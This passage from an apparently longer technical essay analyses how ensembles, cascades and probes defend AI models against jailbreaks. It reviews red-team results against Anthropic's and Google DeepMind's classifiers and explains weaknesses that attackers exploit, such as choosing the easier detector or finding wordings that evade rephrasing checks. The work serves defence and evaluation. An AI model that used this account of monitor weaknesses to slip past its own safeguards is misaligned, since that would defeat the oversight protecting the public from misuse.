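Step 4 requires the system to check every alteration in a known set. An attacker who can only keep each word of a 100-word prompt or replace it with one of four synonyms still has 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) possible versions. For some classifiers and some kinds of alteration, mathematical shortcuts remove the need to check each version. But a real attacker isn't limited to synonyms, and nobody can list all the ways to reword a request.

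We could instead define U(x) as every text that means the same as x. The larger set would then be no larger than U(x), because any text that shares a rewording with x also means the same as x. But step 4 would require a system that recognises every text with the same meaning as a given harmful request, and a company with such a system would hardly need the cascade.

The theorem also assumes the originals come from one fixed distribution. Robust accuracy is an average over that distribution, so a system with 90% robust accuracy may be open to attack on the other 10% of inputs. An attacker who can choose the starting request will choose one of those. If attackers use a kind of request that was rare in the training data, the share of vulnerable inputs can be much higher than 10%.

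### Averaging over rephrasings

A system can check a few rewordings of a post even when it can't check them all. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrases each post several times without changing its meaning. Five detectors based on small language models then score the original and every rephrasing, and the system flags the post if the weighted average of the scores is above a threshold.

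A rephrasing gets less weight if the detectors disagree about it, and a detector gets less weight if its scores change a lot from one rephrasing to another. A small neural network starts from these rules and refines them on labelled data.

Training alternates between the detectors and the weighting network, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The detectors train first, on a mixture of ordinary posts and generated attacks. The network then trains on separate data, because a detector looks more reliable than it is on posts it has already trained on.

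The next table shows what share of attacks succeeded on a set of social media rumours before the team added the learned weights and the training on attacks. The attackers altered characters, words, whole sentences, or several of these at once.

| System | Characters | Words | Sentences | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| One detector with rephrasings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
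| Five detectors with rephrasings | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the rephrasings, which reduced the worst result by 43 percentage points. The four extra detectors reduced it by another 12. They may have helped less because attacks often carry over from one detector to another. Chai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled two classifiers of different designs 85% and 90% of the time.

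When the system used learned weights and was trained on attacks, the three types of attack used in training succeeded 10.6% of the time, and a fourth type, new to the system, succeeded 13.2% of the time. The fourth type succeeded 14.2% of the time against the best rival method given the same five detectors, so the new design lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. Replacing the learned weights with an older weighting rule raised the fourth type's success rate from 13.2% to 15.3%.

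All four attacks are published methods, and none was designed to defeat rephrasing. The team assumed that attackers know how the detector works, and such an attacker could look for wordings that still score low after rephrasing.

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer. If all the detectors' scores have the same variance σ², it simplifies to

1 − σ²/(nδ²),

where n is the number of scores (detectors times versions of the post) and δ is how far the expected average lies on the correct side of the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the limit is 0% for a single score and 98% for 50 scores, for example from five detectors and ten versions.

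This calculation treats the scores as uncorrelated. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the same 50 scores guarantee only 49%, and adding more can never raise the guarantee above 50%. The formula also assumes that the expected average is on the correct side of the threshold, which amounts to assuming an edge. If an attacker finds a request whose rephrasings also tend to look harmless, averaging the scores of more rephrasings makes the wrong answer more certain.

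### When a second detector helps the attacker

Whether a second detector makes evasion harder depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose each detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent.

| The system blocks an input if | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| either detector flags it | 1% | 1.99% |
| both detectors flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

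Under the second rule, an attacker has to fool only one detector and can pick the easier one.

Many deployed systems use a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens every input and passes suspicious ones to a better second stage. If the second stage alone decides whether to flag those inputs, the cascade follows the second rule, because an attack gets through if it evades either stage. Developers compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. For example, a first stage that misses 1% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless inputs, followed by a second stage with the error rates above, misses 10.9% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless inputs.

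The cascade is slightly easier to evade than the second stage alone, but it has a tenth of the false positives and runs the second stage on only about a tenth of the traffic. The company can use the saved computation to run a stronger second stage, or lower the second stage's threshold because there are fewer false positives. A cascade can therefore improve robustness indirectly.

Blum and colleagues' cascade avoids the weakness because each stage decides a case only after checking that no permitted alteration could have changed its answer. A commercial first stage lets an input through when its score is low, without this check.

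### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of a combined system. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some field. This goal is more modest than blocking every harmful answer, and it fits the threat Anthropic has in mind, a non-expert who needs reliable help with many steps of making a weapon.

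In the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype with one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

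The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version had only a small effect on refusals, as described earlier, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, so they provide little evidence about the version that was practical to deploy.

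Testers later broke a system with the same two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks of it, which took an average of 27 hours each. They then tested three replacements. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Cost is relative to the two-classifier system.

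| System | Cost | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

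The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. It also had the fewest breaks per query over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it.

The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, and each query independently had the same chance of success, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the company changed the test questions and rewards partway through.

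Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends on who is looking. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third system in the table either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still get worse advice from the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected the model's score on a test of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that other attacks could lower the score less.

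### A weighted vote between two detectors

In the last system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which adds the two detectors' scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

If the detectors cast yes-or-no votes, the probe would decide every case under those weights. Adding scores lets the more confident detector outweigh the other. For example, if a positive total means "harmful", a probe score of −1 and a classifier score of +3 give 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 3 = 0.8, so the system blocks the exchange even though the probe has the larger weight.

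The pair works well because the two detectors make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two classifiers were with each other. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also reduced successful attacks by more than adding a second classifier did. The probe and the classifiers had learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from what they read: one sees activations and the other sees text. (The team chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges it used for testing, which makes every combination look slightly better than it would on new attacks.)

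Probes also take little enough compute to use in the numbers that boosting requires. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. Online BBM needs 921 learners for a 1% error rate with an edge of 0.1. If they were all linear probes, together they would use about 4% as much compute as that classifier. Finding 921 probes that keep an edge over random guessing would be harder, since they would all read the same activations and could miss the same harmful outputs.

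### Google's probe and language model

Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattack requests, described earlier, costs about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues report error rates for the separate detectors that show why the detectors are useful together.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
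| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is better on long attacks and known jailbreaks, and the language model is better on the other two kinds of attack. Ideally the cascade would use each where it is stronger, but it chooses between them based on the probe's confidence. If the probe confidently classifies a generated jailbreak as harmless, the cascade doesn't pass it to the language model.

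Kramár and colleagues compare systems by a weighted average error, in which false positives on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. The probe's weighted error is only 2.6%, although it misses more than 40% of the generated jailbreaks. The weighting is sensible for a product with mostly harmless users, but a system with a lower score isn't necessarily harder to evade.

### Attackers who adapt to the combination

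Other results suggest that a determined attacker can often defeat a combination. In a 2017 study of image classifiers, ensembles of weak defences were barely stronger than their best member. In 2025, researchers used boosting to train a decision-tree model on the outputs of five guardrails. The model improved on the strongest guardrail, but an attack aimed at guardrails still evaded it most of the time. Also in 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories tested published defences and found that attacks adapted to each one could defeat most of them.

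These findings are consistent with Anthropic's results. The people who attacked its classifiers could also adapt, and they found serious breaks, but only after many hours of work. Together, the results suggest that a good combination makes attacks take more time and effort without making them impossible. How much that helps depends on the attacker. The one serious break of the newest system took thirty hours of skilled work, which may deter a casual user but not an organised group, and a group that succeeds can share its method.

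### What is missing from boosting

The deployed systems resemble boosting in that their members make different errors, some systems combine their members' scores with weights, and developers retrain on attacks that got through. Cunningham and colleagues evidently trained their probes on some people's attacks, because they tested the probes on exchanges from other people whose attacks they had never used for training.

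However, the training lacks boosting's central step of training each new learner on the cases the earlier ones handled badly. Anthropic's probe and classifier learn from similar data, and any difference between them is a fortunate result of their designs. Chai and colleagues come closer, because they train all five detectors to reduce the error of the combined score, so the posts that the combination gets wrong have the most influence. But the detectors learn from those posts together, and none is required to correct the others.

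Nobody has verified an edge for these systems either. A first check would be to collect the attacks that the probe misses, add harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, and measure whether the classifier is right on clearly more than half of this set by weight. A low correlation between the detectors' scores isn't enough, because two detectors can have a low correlation overall and still miss the same few attacks. Even a good result would apply only to the collected attacks, whereas Online BBM needs an edge on whatever attackers send next.

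Without an edge there is no mistake bound, and test results are a weak substitute for one. Nobody in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak of the newest system in 198,000 queries. If every query had the same independent chance of finding one, we could be 95% confident that this chance was below about 15 in a million. But real attackers learn from their earlier attempts, so their chance of success rises over time.

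By late 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

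By that reasoning, a classifier's miss rate may be acceptable for one model but too high for a more capable one, because each request that gets through can give an attacker more dangerous help. A bound on the number of mistakes would stay the same when the company released a stronger model, even though each mistake could do more harm.
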